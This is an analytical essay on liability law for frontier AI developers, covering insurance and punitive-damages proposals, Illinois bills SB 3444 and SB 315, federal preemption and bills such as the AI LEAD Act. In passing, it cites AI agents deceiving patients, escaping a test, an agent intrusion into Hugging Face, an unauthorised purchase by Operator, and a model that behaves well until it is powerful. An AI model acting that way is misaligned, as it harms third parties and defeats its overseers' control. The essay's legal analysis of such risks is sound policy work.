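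For AI, $16 billion would cover less than 2 per cent of the $1 trillion loss. Frontier developers could together cover much more. An essay in Lawfare proposes "shared residual liability", under which other frontier firms would share the damages that the responsible one could not pay. With five firms worth $100 billion each, victims could in principle collect $500 billion. The responsible firm's expected bill would still be $100 million, and each of its four rivals would face the same expected bill for a risk it did not create. This would give the firms a strong reason to watch each other, but they would also need some power to inspect a rival or make it stop. The most careful firm would understandably resent paying for harm caused by a careless rival.

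Government can also act as the insurer. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, criticises how the US government set its fee for insuring nuclear operators, which was a plant's maximum power multiplied by a fixed rate. An operator could reduce its fee by building a smaller plant but not by running the plant more safely. Trout would instead charge AI developers for each large training run according to its estimated risk, and spend some of the money on safety research.

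The risk estimates would come from a survey of experts, including the developers. Under a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, people would earn more for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted, which makes honesty the best strategy if most others are honest. Developers would still want to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's own answers when setting its fee. These measures might well produce honest answers, but they can't make them accurate if nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. Trout also admits that a government could not compensate anyone for human extinction.

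### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Weil would make developers pay for catastrophic risks in lawsuits over smaller injuries. His example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug and deceives patients into taking part. Some of them become ill and sue. A system that deceives people might have done something far worse, so Weil would add punitive damages for that risk.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (Weil, 2024), he calculates a claimant's punitive damages *S* as

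*S* = *N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub> / *C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub> / *E*<sub>A</sub>).

*N* is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages. *C*<sub>P</sub> is the claimant's own compensation, and *C*<sub>T</sub> is the total expected harm for which people could collect damages. *E*<sub>P</sub> measures how much precautions against the claimant's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halved the expected injury would also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they would cut it by only a tenth. *E*<sub>A</sub> is the average of this measure over all compensable injuries.

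In the $1 trillion example, *N* is $900 million, which is the $900 billion the developer could not pay multiplied by the 1 in 1,000 odds of the catastrophe. Suppose the model's deceptions also cause $90 million of ordinary harm. A patient who lost $1 million, and whose injury had an average connection to the catastrophic risk, would receive another $10 million in punitive damages. If the connection were half as close as average, she would receive $5 million. The developer would pay $900 million in punitive damages across all claimants. Together with the $100 million it already expects to lose in a catastrophe, that would bring its expected liability to the full $1 billion, and the $300 million safeguard would become worth buying.

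The result depends heavily on the estimate of the risk. If an expert persuaded the jury that the odds were 1 in 100, the patient's $10 million would become $100 million, and at 1 in 10,000 it would fall to $1 million. Weil suggests testing whether a model could cause each kind of catastrophe and whether it would try, using only what a reasonable developer could have known at the time. In a commentary for LawAI, he replies that such risks are not hard to estimate only in liability cases. That is true, but a regulator can often manage with a rougher estimate. The $80 million safeguard is worth requiring if the odds are worse than about 1 in 6,000, whereas a jury applying Weil's formula has to choose a number. Trout fears that the signal to developers would be so unreliable that they might prefer to invest in good lawyers.

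The constitutional limits on punitive damages are a more immediate obstacle. The patient's award is already ten times her compensation, above the single-digit ratio the Supreme Court usually allows, and the ratio would be 100 to 1 if the ordinary harm came to only $9 million. *Philip Morris v. Williams* also bars juries from punishing a defendant for harming people outside the case, which would exclude almost all the victims of a catastrophe. The Court has let judges weigh the harm a claimant might have suffered, but in this case they could count only the danger to the patient herself.

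Weil's proposal would also mean dropping the usual requirement of malice or recklessness. He thinks state courts have the power to do this but that legislation is more likely. A legislature could avoid much of the constitutional difficulty by charging the developer a fee in advance, which is close to what Trout proposes.

Some catastrophes may come without smaller injuries first. If a model behaved well until it was powerful enough to do enormous damage, no one would have grounds to sue beforehand. Replying to a reader, Weil conceded that his proposal would not work very well if developers expected these earlier injuries to be rare. He also accepted that companies might try to prevent the smaller injuries without making a catastrophe less likely. In the example, preventing every deception that led to a lawsuit would save the developer $900 million in punitive damages, even if the chance of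 a catastrophe stayed at 1 in 1,000. Weil would give heavy weight to how closely each injury is related to the catastrophe, which helps a court divide up the punitive damages but doesn't help when there is no claimant.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Safety tests can show that a developer was careful, but they can also show that it knew of a danger, and Ramakrishnan worries more about the latter. Bad results can help claimants prove that the model caused their injuries. A company that wants to avoid creating such evidence may test less, or stop investigating when the first results look bad.

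Like AI developers, makers of drugs and cars are tempted not to look for evidence that their products cause harm, but regulators can require them to test their products and report hazards. Ramakrishnan thinks the temptation is more dangerous in AI because society depends on a few developers to discover risks that outsiders barely understand. Strict liability would not remove the temptation, because evidence of serious fault would still increase the damages. Evidence that a model causes harm would cost the company even more than under negligence, because the company could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful.

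Kierans and colleagues argue the opposite, that thorough safety records reduce a responsible developer's exposure to liability. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that good records can help an operator. Each argument is plausible for a different kind of company. A developer that expects to find problems it can fix cheaply has every reason to look for them and record what it did, while one that suspects its most profitable model has a fault it can't fix has good reason not to look. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, the second company is liable only if it leaves evidence of its suspicion.

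American policy currently demands that developers disclose incidents but also favors liability, which may discourage disclosure. According to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new safety rules. In October, the administration's AI task force also told developers to disclose incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences. After OpenAI published a detailed account of the Hugging Face intrusion, a nonprofit and the state of California sued the company. Other developers may well conclude that it is safer to publish less detail.

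### Protecting research or requiring it

One response is to stop claimants from using safety research as evidence. American judges already usually bar a claimant from using a later safety improvement to prove earlier carelessness, even though it may be useful evidence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make improvements. In 2005 Congress protected the analyses of medical errors that hospitals send to approved safety organisations. Patients' lawyers generally can't use these analyses, but they can still use the patient's medical records.

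A blanket version of this rule for AI would be a bad bargain. Richard Grimshaw might never have won punitive damages from Ford if the company could have kept its crash tests secret. A narrower rule is easier to defend. It could protect only voluntary research that the developer promptly reported to a regulator, and leave chat logs, injury figures and decisions about release open to claimants. Even then, a company might label an embarrassing document as research. (Many researchers outside the companies want a different protection, so that developers cannot sue or ban them for testing models in good faith.)

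Ramakrishnan would use penalties instead. If a developer harmed someone, a legislature could impose extra damages for not having taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or for not having hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and senior managers who had failed to hire such investigators could be personally liable. These penalties make ignorance more expensive, but most versions apply only after somebody wins a lawsuit. A company whose failure to investigate keeps a diffuse harm hidden may never be sued.

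Rules that apply before anyone is hurt do not depend on a lawsuit or on the company's wealth, which Shavell sees as their main advantage over liability when a business can't pay the damages it would owe. But a regulator may not know which precautions to require, and a company that obeys the rules still doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it may do too much of a risky activity. Weil argues in an essay for LawAI that liability can work even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is, because companies pay for injuries that have actually happened. This advantage holds for common injuries but disappears for uninsurable catastrophes, where his own formula requires an estimate of the risk.

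In 2024, Ramakrishnan wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed rules might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. He now thinks these abilities are emerging, and wants the law to require developers to investigate risks and to let government officials or independent experts check their work. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again)* that Anthropic has delayed training its next model and is also asking for mandatory checks.

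Mandatory testing would remove much of the incentive that Ramakrishnan worries about, since a developer could no longer avoid bad evidence by not looking for it. Once a bad result was on record, the threat of punitive damages would give the developer a reason to fix the problem. But a regulator can require tests only for dangers that someone has already thought of. Developers would still have to look for new ones voluntarily, and a narrow protection for safety research would be most useful for that work.

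## Proposals to limit the liability of frontier developers

Some legislators would go well beyond a narrow protection for safety research and offer a liability shield to developers that publish how they manage risk. A liability shield protects a defendant that meets stated conditions from suit or damages. The clearest example is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), better known as SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026.

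### Who and what SB 3444 covers

The liability shield protects anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. A frontier model is one whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations or cost more than $100 million in computing. A hospital or app company that deploys someone else's model gets no protection. Victims of a disaster could still sue it, though it would usually have far less money than the developer.

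The shield applies only to "critical harms", in which the model caused or "materially enabled" the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights. The harm must also have resulted from either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct "with no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime if a human did it, including a crime that requires only negligence.

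A developer would lose the shield if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so victims could still sue a developer that knew of a serious danger and had no good reason to accept it. The bill would end victims' claims in negligence, strict liability and product liability. Nothing in the clause limits the shield to private lawsuits, so a developer could also try to use it against a government that sued over a public nuisance.

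The table assumes that the developer was careless but not reckless and met the bill's other conditions.

| What happens | Negligence claim against the developer |
|---|---|
| An agent escapes from a test and wrecks computers worth $2 billion | Ends, if a human who did the same would be guilty of a crime |
| A criminal uses a model to write a worm and directs the attack, with the same result | Probably survives, because a human directed the attack |
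| Terrorists use a model to build a chemical weapon and kill 150 people | Ends |
| An agent wrongly spends $5 belonging to each of 10 million people | Unaffected, because the total is only $50 million |
| A chatbot encourages 120 users to kill themselves over three years | Uncertain |

In the first two rows, the developer would have more protection when its model attacks people by itself than when a criminal directs the attack, which is odd because the developer has more control over the model than over the criminal.

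### What the developer has to do in return

The developer must publish a safety and security protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a transparency report on the release date. The protocol has to summarise how the developer tests for critical harms, what results would worry it, how it reduces the risks and how it protects the model's weights. The transparency report summarises the test results and the developer's response to them.

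These duties are light. The bill sets no minimum standard for the tests and requires no audit. The protocol must explain "whether and how" outsiders will check the developer's work, so a developer could write that none will. The developer has to follow the protocol only until release, so it would keep its liability shield even if it then neglected the monitoring it had promised.

Other clauses make the conditions easier to meet. A developer needs neither document if it reasonably expects that a new model's abilities and risks will not differ materially from those of a model it has already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol can also qualify by agreeing to follow the safety rules in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or by letting a federal agency test its models. Complying with another state's substantially similar law also counts. California and New York already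 have transparency laws for frontier developers, so a large company might well obtain the Illinois shield without doing anything new.

The clause on alternative ways to qualify is also badly drafted. A developer that uses it counts as complying with the whole of subsection (a), which contains both the recklessness condition and the duty to publish. A defendant could therefore argue that a testing agreement with a federal agency protects it even if it was reckless. A court would probably reject this argument, since people do not ordinarily "comply" with a condition about their state of mind, but the legislature could easily have ruled it out.

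### Whether scattered injuries can add up

The bill does not require the 100 victims to be hurt in the same event or even the same year. On a literal reading, a developer could reach the threshold by adding together injuries from separate conversations. The hypothetical update causes 2,000 extra injuries a year, 20 times the minimum.

The developer would still have to show that the injuries came about by one of the two routes. Encouraging a suicide can be a crime in many states, so a series of suicides after conversations with a chatbot might qualify. The families would reply that the user's part in every conversation was meaningful human intervention. The developer would answer that no human at the company reviewed what its chatbot wrote. The bill does not define meaningful human intervention, so either side could win.

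If the developer won, its liability would fall as the harm grew. Suppose its carelessness seriously injured 99 people, each of whom lost $1 million and could prove causation. It would owe $99 million, but if one more person were injured, it would owe nothing. To avoid liability this way, the developer would have to prove that its own model had caused at least 100 of the injuries. Statistics could help it prove this, even though they cannot help an individual victim.

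A judge would have good reasons to avoid this result. Courts often read statutes that take away common-law claims narrowly, and a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion suggests that the drafters had disasters in mind. But a developer could point out that the same legislature limited another AI law, SB 315, to harm "arising from a single incident" and left those words out here. The narrow reading seems better, though a family suing over one death should not have to depend on a court adopting it.

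### OpenAI's support and the bill's fate

OpenAI backed Illinois bill SB 3444, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice said that approaches like this reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for the company, argued against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework. SB 3444 would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers, so a federal transparency law with no liability shield would end the Illinois shield.

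The bill stalled in the spring. Its official record, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026), lists three extensions of the committee deadline. On 22 May, the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee, which decides whether bills advance.

### SB 315, which requires audits but grants no immunity

A week later, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, and Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect in January 2027. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

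Only the state can enforce these duties. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The money goes into a state fund, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The law gives injured people no private right of action, so they cannot sue a developer simply for breaking it.

SB 315 does not give developers immunity, so someone injured by a model can still bring an ordinary negligence claim. The claimant may be able to cite a breach of SB 315 as evidence that the developer was careless, and the published audit summaries could also help. Under SB 3444, by contrast, publishing a report would help the developer defeat the claim.

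SB 315 does little to address diffuse harm directly. It covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as those involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. An update that injures 2,000 people in 2,000 separate conversations falls outside that definition. The penalties are also small compared with what a large developer could save by skipping a $500 million fix.

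### Trading immunity for openness

SB 3444 is one version of a more general bargain in which companies receive immunity from tort liability if they accept audits or disclose their practices. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls this immunity the "carrot" and tort liability the "stick". The "net" is a fund that compensates victims without deciding who was at fault.

The best argument for shielding developers from lawsuits is that it would encourage openness. A company that nobody could sue would have less reason to avoid investigating its faults or to hide the results, and regulators and rivals could learn from its mistakes before more people were hurt. Haykel also points out that AI agents can cause harm even when nobody has been grossly careless in designing or deploying them. For example, OpenAI's agent Operator made an unauthorised purchase despite safeguards meant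 to prevent this.

Immunity also makes costs more predictable. A developer can budget for an audit, but not for damages that depend on which safeguards a jury thinks a new technology needed. Insurers cannot sell the developer enough cover for a catastrophe. This matters most to a small laboratory that could pay for an audit but would not survive one large judgment.

Victims of some diffuse harms would also give up very little. The injured users in the invented example cannot prove causation under the ordinary rule, so their claims would fail anyway. Nearly everyone would be better off if the developer got immunity from those claims in return for giving its injury figures to a regulator that could order the $500 million fix.

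SB 3444 limits liability for the wrong harms. It leaves most small, scattered claims alone and removes claims over disasters, where causation is often easier to prove and each victim may have lost enough to sue. The immunity also covers losses that a developer could pay. A company worth $100 billion could pay for a $5 billion disaster, but under the bill the victims would get nothing from it unless they could prove recklessness.

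The shield would also weaken the incentive to take care. Under negligence, the $80 million safeguard against a $1 trillion catastrophe was worth its price to the developer. With the shield, it would save the developer money only if leaving it out would be reckless. The safeguard prevents $500 million of expected harm, about six times its cost. That is enough to make omitting it careless, but a court might well doubt that the omission shows indifference. The shield would give a company another reason not to look for dangers, since ignorance would help it keep its protection.

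Disclosure can replace these incentives only if somebody acts on it. Few users would notice a report that their annual risk had risen from 10 to 11 in 100,000, and people who never use the product could do little about it.

Audits may not make up for reduced liability either. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, warns that when AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors will compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He thinks that under SB 315, the uncertain prospect of a tort suit would be the main deterrent to hiring a rubber-stamp auditor. If he is right, offering companies immunity in return for an audit would remove one of their main reasons to commission a good one.

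SB 3444 also provides no money for victims, unlike the American schemes for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries. A better version of the bargain would combine Haykel's proposed liability protection for developers with his proposed compensation for victims, or give developers less than full immunity. For example, a legislature could treat a rigorous audit as evidence of reasonable care and let claimants try to prove otherwise.

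### How Congress could remove state claims

Most tort law is state law, and valid federal law preempts, or overrides, state law that conflicts with it. Congress could therefore end tort claims against AI developers through a statute that doesn't mention tort claims, depending on how judges interpret it.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart treatment. Federal regulators had approved the device, and a federal statute barred states from adding their own "requirements" for such devices. The Supreme Court held that a duty under tort law is a requirement too, so he could not sue over the catheter's design. Even a statute that expressly preserves tort claims may not protect all of them. The federal statute in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) had such a clause, but the Court still rejected a claim that a car should have had an airbag,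 because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026, would have preserved most tort claims. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that the draft would override, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. However, section 121 contained an exception for common-law remedies, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) also says that common-law remedies, including product liability claims, would survive.

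The exception matters because the draft defined development broadly. According to Bullock, development included training a model, evaluating it and deciding whether it was safe enough to deploy, which are the decisions that a negligence claim over a careless release would challenge. The exception might not protect a new state statute making frontier developers strictly liable, because a statute is not common law. Bullock notes that no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so how courts would interpret it is uncertain.

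Obernolte and Trahan's formal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), followed in July and went to committee on the 23rd, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would override fewer state laws than the draft, but section 9 omits the draft's mention of common-law claims and its time limit. The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting.

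Most tort claims would probably survive section 9, which preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, such as negligence law. But the section also covers any "other requirement", which resembles the wording in *Riegel*. A developer could argue that a jury verdict for failing to disclose a catastrophic risk, or for failing to hire outside testers, imposes a new obligation in one of the three areas. A claim that the developer carelessly released a dangerous model would be much more likely to survive. Congress could remove most of this uncertainty by restoring the exception from the June draft.

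The FRONTIER Act grants immunity only to licensed auditors, not to developers. People could sue an auditor over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. They would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. People who lost only property could not sue the auditor. The immunity has a sensible purpose, since few firms would agree to assess a model if one mistake could leave them owing billions of dollars. The bill relies instead on a federal official who licenses auditors and must revoke the licence of any auditor whose work proves inadequate.

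### The leaked Anthropic bill

On 16 October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. Neither that article nor *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a clause that would end claims for damages.

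The draft seems to pose a greater threat to court orders. According to Hashim, it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thinks it would probably make it harder to get a court to block or restrict a frontier model. A state that sued over a public nuisance might then be able to recover money for the damage but not stop the dangerous activity. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has since said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

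Federal law can preempt state AI rules without giving developers immunity. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposes a federal law that would override state AI rules but rely on the common law to compensate people for actual harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September combines preemption with a federal duty of care for AI companies. The value of that duty to victims would depend on whether they could sue for a breach themselves.

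### The administration's refusal

The Trump administration has publicly rejected a liability shield. On 21 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that AI companies could not warn of a 10 per cent chance of human extinction and then ask the government to relieve them of liability. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "These labs need to take responsibility for themselves." Bessent also blamed OpenAI's management, not its agents, for the Hugging Face intrusion. David Sacks took a similar position on responsibility in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, though he also thought fears about AI were "becoming a panic".

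The administration relies mainly on existing laws. President Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies. But refusing to grant immunity does not close the gaps in criminal and negligence law that the Hugging Face intrusion exposed.

Bessent's refusal also doesn't bind Congress or the states. In March, the White House had asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. The existing liability that Bessent wants companies to face comes mostly from state law, so a broadly worded preemption statute could give developers much of the protection he refused them.

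## Proposals to extend developers' liability

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that experts doubt whether existing American liability law covers rogue AI agents, and Eastland expects disputes over who pays. Some members of Congress want to settle these questions by statute. They have until 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends and any bill it has not passed lapses.

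### A federal claim for defective AI

The U.S. *AI LEAD Act* is the most fully developed proposal. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. It would let people sue in federal court over harm from an AI system. The bill defines AI systems to include almost any software that makes predictions or recommendations, so it would apply to a bank's credit-scoring formula as well as to a frontier model.

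A claimant could win by proving that the developer was careless in designing the system or warning about its risks, or broke an express promise about it. The developer would also be strictly liable, even if it had taken all possible care, for a system in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to people when used or misused in a foreseeable way.

For a claim of careless design, the claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill does not clearly extend this requirement to the strict claim. The difference could matter to the 200 people in the invented example whom the $100 million filter failed to protect. They would lose a claim of careless design, because the full fix was not worth its extra cost. They might have a better chance with the strict claim, but they would still have to show that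 the system was defective. The strict claim's wording comes from a 1965 section of the Restatement (Second), whose commentary defines danger by what ordinary consumers expect. That test is of little use for such a small rise in injuries.

The bill defines "design" to include training, testing, the choice of training data and any unexpected behaviour that appears in the system. This definition answers much of Ramakrishnan's complaint that product liability directs jurors to the wrong question, because a jury could treat inadequate testing as careless design. It is less helpful to a claimant who alleges that the company employed too few people to watch for misuse after release.

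### Losses of money, and who could claim them

The bill departs most from ordinary tort law in the losses it covers, which include "financial or reputational injury" and emotional distress as well as physical injury and property damage. The 10 million people who each lost $5 to an agent's error could sue the developer for careless design, whether or not they were its customers. As a class, they could claim the full $50 million plus reasonable lawyers' fees.

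The same clause could also produce very large claims that few people would want courts to hear. If a chatbot gave a wrong answer about a company's accounts and the answer spread online, thousands of shareholders might sell at a loss, and each would have a financial injury. The bill sets no limit on such claims beyond proximate cause, so judges would have to set the limits that *Ultramares* now provides.

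Contracts would be less of an obstacle under the AI LEAD Act, which would make unenforceable any term that waives a claimant's rights, "proscribes any forum or procedure" or unreasonably limits liability. A ban on class actions seems to be such a term. Congress can override federal arbitration law, which California could not do in *Concepcion*, but it must do so clearly. In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), the Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause even though a federal statute referred to consumers' "right to sue" and voided any waiver of their rights. The AI LEAD Act's wording goes further than that statute's, but mentioning arbitration explicitly would be safer.

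Businesses may be worse off because, read literally, the bill gives a company like Hugging Face no claim of its own. The bill's findings refer to harm to businesses, and its definition of a claimant includes companies, but the section that creates the right to sue gives it only to individuals, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General. A court might overlook this mismatch, since the headings of the main sections also mention harm to a "business or consumer", but the sponsors could fix it by changing one word.

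### When the developer cannot pay

If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could have to pay everything the developer would have owed. For example, a patient injured by a bankrupt start-up's diagnostic model could claim from the hospital that used it. The hospital could try to recover the money from the start-up, but that right is worth little when the company is bankrupt.

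If deployers had to pay damages that developers couldn't, they would have a reason to check their suppliers' finances. Suppose a hospital can buy a model from a start-up for $1 million a year or a similar one from a large company for $1.2 million. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the start-up's model will cause $20 million of injuries that the start-up can't pay for, its expected cost to the hospital rises by $400,000 to $1.4 million, so the hospital would choose the large company. Patients would benefit, but small developers would find it harder to attract customers unless they could buy insurance.

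The definition of a deployer also includes anyone who uses an AI system for "personal" purposes. On a literal reading, an ordinary user of a failed company's agent could owe what the company would have owed. The bill says only that a deployer "may" be liable in this situation, so a judge could refuse to hold the user liable. Explicitly excluding personal users would be better.

Making a deployer such as a hospital liable in the developer's place would not cover the damages from a $1 trillion catastrophe, which would bankrupt the hospital too. The bill does not require developers to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of assets.

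### Liability when agents hack

Hawley's other proposal, the AI Agent Accountability Act, deals only with hacking. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced it by 1 October 2026, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hackers only if they gained access intentionally. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm warned that this kind of requirement, written for human offenders, could limit prosecutions over AI agents.

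*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarises the bill's two main tests for liability. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to adopt reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Both would face civil claims and criminal charges.

The developer's test looks much more like negligence than recklessness. Two days before the bill's introduction was reported, Hawley had announced a plan to make AI companies liable for "reckless" design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The lower standard helps victims, since it is easier to prove that safeguards were unreasonable than that a company consciously disregarded the danger. Murphy has suggested that executives could go to prison, but the lower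 standard is harder to justify in a criminal case, because prosecutors should normally have to prove more than carelessness to imprison someone.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids civil suits under it for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. A claim that a developer left out reasonable safeguards could easily fall within that ban, so the bill needs to override it clearly. The Act also generally requires at least $5,000 of losses in a year before a victim can sue. If an agent entered a gym's booking system to get one person into a class, the gym would probably not qualify unless Congress changed that requirement too.

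The table compares the two bills.

| | AI LEAD Act | Hawley–Murphy bill |
|---|---|---|
| Fault required | Carelessness in design or warnings, or a broken promise; none for a dangerous defect | For developers, no reasonable safeguards despite actual or expected knowledge that the agent could hack; for operators, knowledge that it would recklessly cause damage |
| Protection for strangers | Yes, without a contract | Yes, because hacking victims are usually strangers |
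| Losses | Physical, property, financial, reputational and emotional | Damage and loss from hacking |
| Proof of causation | More likely than not, with an inference from some malfunctions | Link between the hack and the loss |
| Who can act for many victims | A class of individuals, a state attorney general or the US Attorney General | A state attorney general or the US Attorney General |
| If the firm cannot pay | The deployer may have to pay | Executives may face prison, but that compensates nobody |

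Criminal penalties have one advantage over damages, since a manager who is indifferent to debts the company could never pay would still care about going to prison.

### Drafts that start from a particular victim or product

Lori Trahan, one of the two sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, released a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. The name stands for Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct, according to the news release carried by Targeted News Service. The draft concerns harm by AI agents and would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

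Proposals to extend liability should start with third parties because, unlike customers, they have no influence over the developer. Giving third parties a right to sue would settle whether the developer owed them a duty, which is a serious obstacle when they have lost only money. That right would not be enough on its own, because Hugging Face's main losses were probably the costs of investigating the intrusion and improving its security, and it could recover little unless those costs counted as harm.

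Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, has drafted a much broader bill called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which she had not formally introduced as of March. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, developers would face claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. Covered losses would include financial harm, reputational injury and psychological anguish, and contracts could not waive claimants' rights. These provisions closely resemble those of the AI LEAD Act. When the developer and the deployer both contributed to the harm, a victim could collect the full amount from either, which would help if one was bankrupt.

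Her draft adds a duty of care for chatbots. A breach would count as an unfair or deceptive practice under the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Commission enforces and private individuals cannot sue under. The duty is still useful for small, scattered losses because the Commission, like a state attorney general, can act without victims suing. But the Commission has limited staff and its priorities change with the administration, so the duty may go unenforced for years.

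New Jersey Assembly Bill 5607 would treat chatbots as products, which would settle in that state the question that the *Garcia* ruling left open. However, New Jersey's Product Liability Act replaces most other claims over harm from a product, including negligence, and the state's highest court relied partly on it when it rejected a public nuisance suit over lead paint in 2007. If the bill puts chatbots under that Act without an exception, a family could gain a product claim but lose its negligence claim. The Act generally covers physical injury and property damage rather than financial loss, so it would not help people who each lost $5.

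Gabriel Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues for changing the law so that AI companies are liable both for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks. When an AI agent hacks someone, there is usually an identifiable victim and a developer that can pay, so the obstacle is establishing that the developer is responsible. In a catastrophe, responsibility may be obvious, but the damages exceed what the developer can pay. The two congressional bills focus on responsibility, and neither would make a developer bear the expected cost of a disaster larger than its assets.

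### The update with 200 million users

Under the AI LEAD Act, the 22,000 injured users in the invented example could easily show that the $500 million fix was a reasonable alternative design. But they would still lose, because the bill keeps the ordinary standard of proof and the probability of causation is only 9 per cent.

One clause lets a court infer that a defect caused an injury if that kind of incident "ordinarily occurs" because of a defect. This would help someone whose chatbot suddenly urged her to drink bleach, but not these users, because 20,000 people a year already suffered the same injury before the update.

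A class action would put all 22,000 claims before one judge without making any of them more likely to succeed. A state attorney general would have a better chance, because the bill would allow a state to seek a court order as well as damages for individuals. As in a public nuisance case, a judge could order the developer to install the fix without deciding whom the update had hurt. The developer would object that the bill defines liability in terms of harm "to the claimant", and the state itself has not been hurt. A court would probably reject that objection, because accepting it would make the attorney general's right to sue almost pointless.

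The next year's users would be safer, but the injured users would still get nothing. Adding one sentence on proportional payment would let the court award each of the 22,000 about $91,000. Congress could instead require the developer to pay the $2 billion into a fund.

Blackburn's duty of care would offer a similar route through the Federal Trade Commission if the assistant counted as a chatbot. The New Jersey bill would prevent a dispute over whether the assistant was a product, but the causation problem would remain. Trahan's draft has little relevance because most of the injured people are users, and the Hawley–Murphy bill does not apply because nobody's computer was hacked.

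### An agent in a stranger's system

The Hawley–Murphy bill would make the biggest difference to a company in Hugging Face's position. OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity abilities, so it could hardly deny knowing that they could hack, and the dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. A court can answer that from OpenAI's own records, such as those showing how its team responded after seeing agents reach the internet in May. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already counts the cost of responding to an intrusion as a loss, so Hugging Face would avoid the gap that negligence law leaves for such costs.

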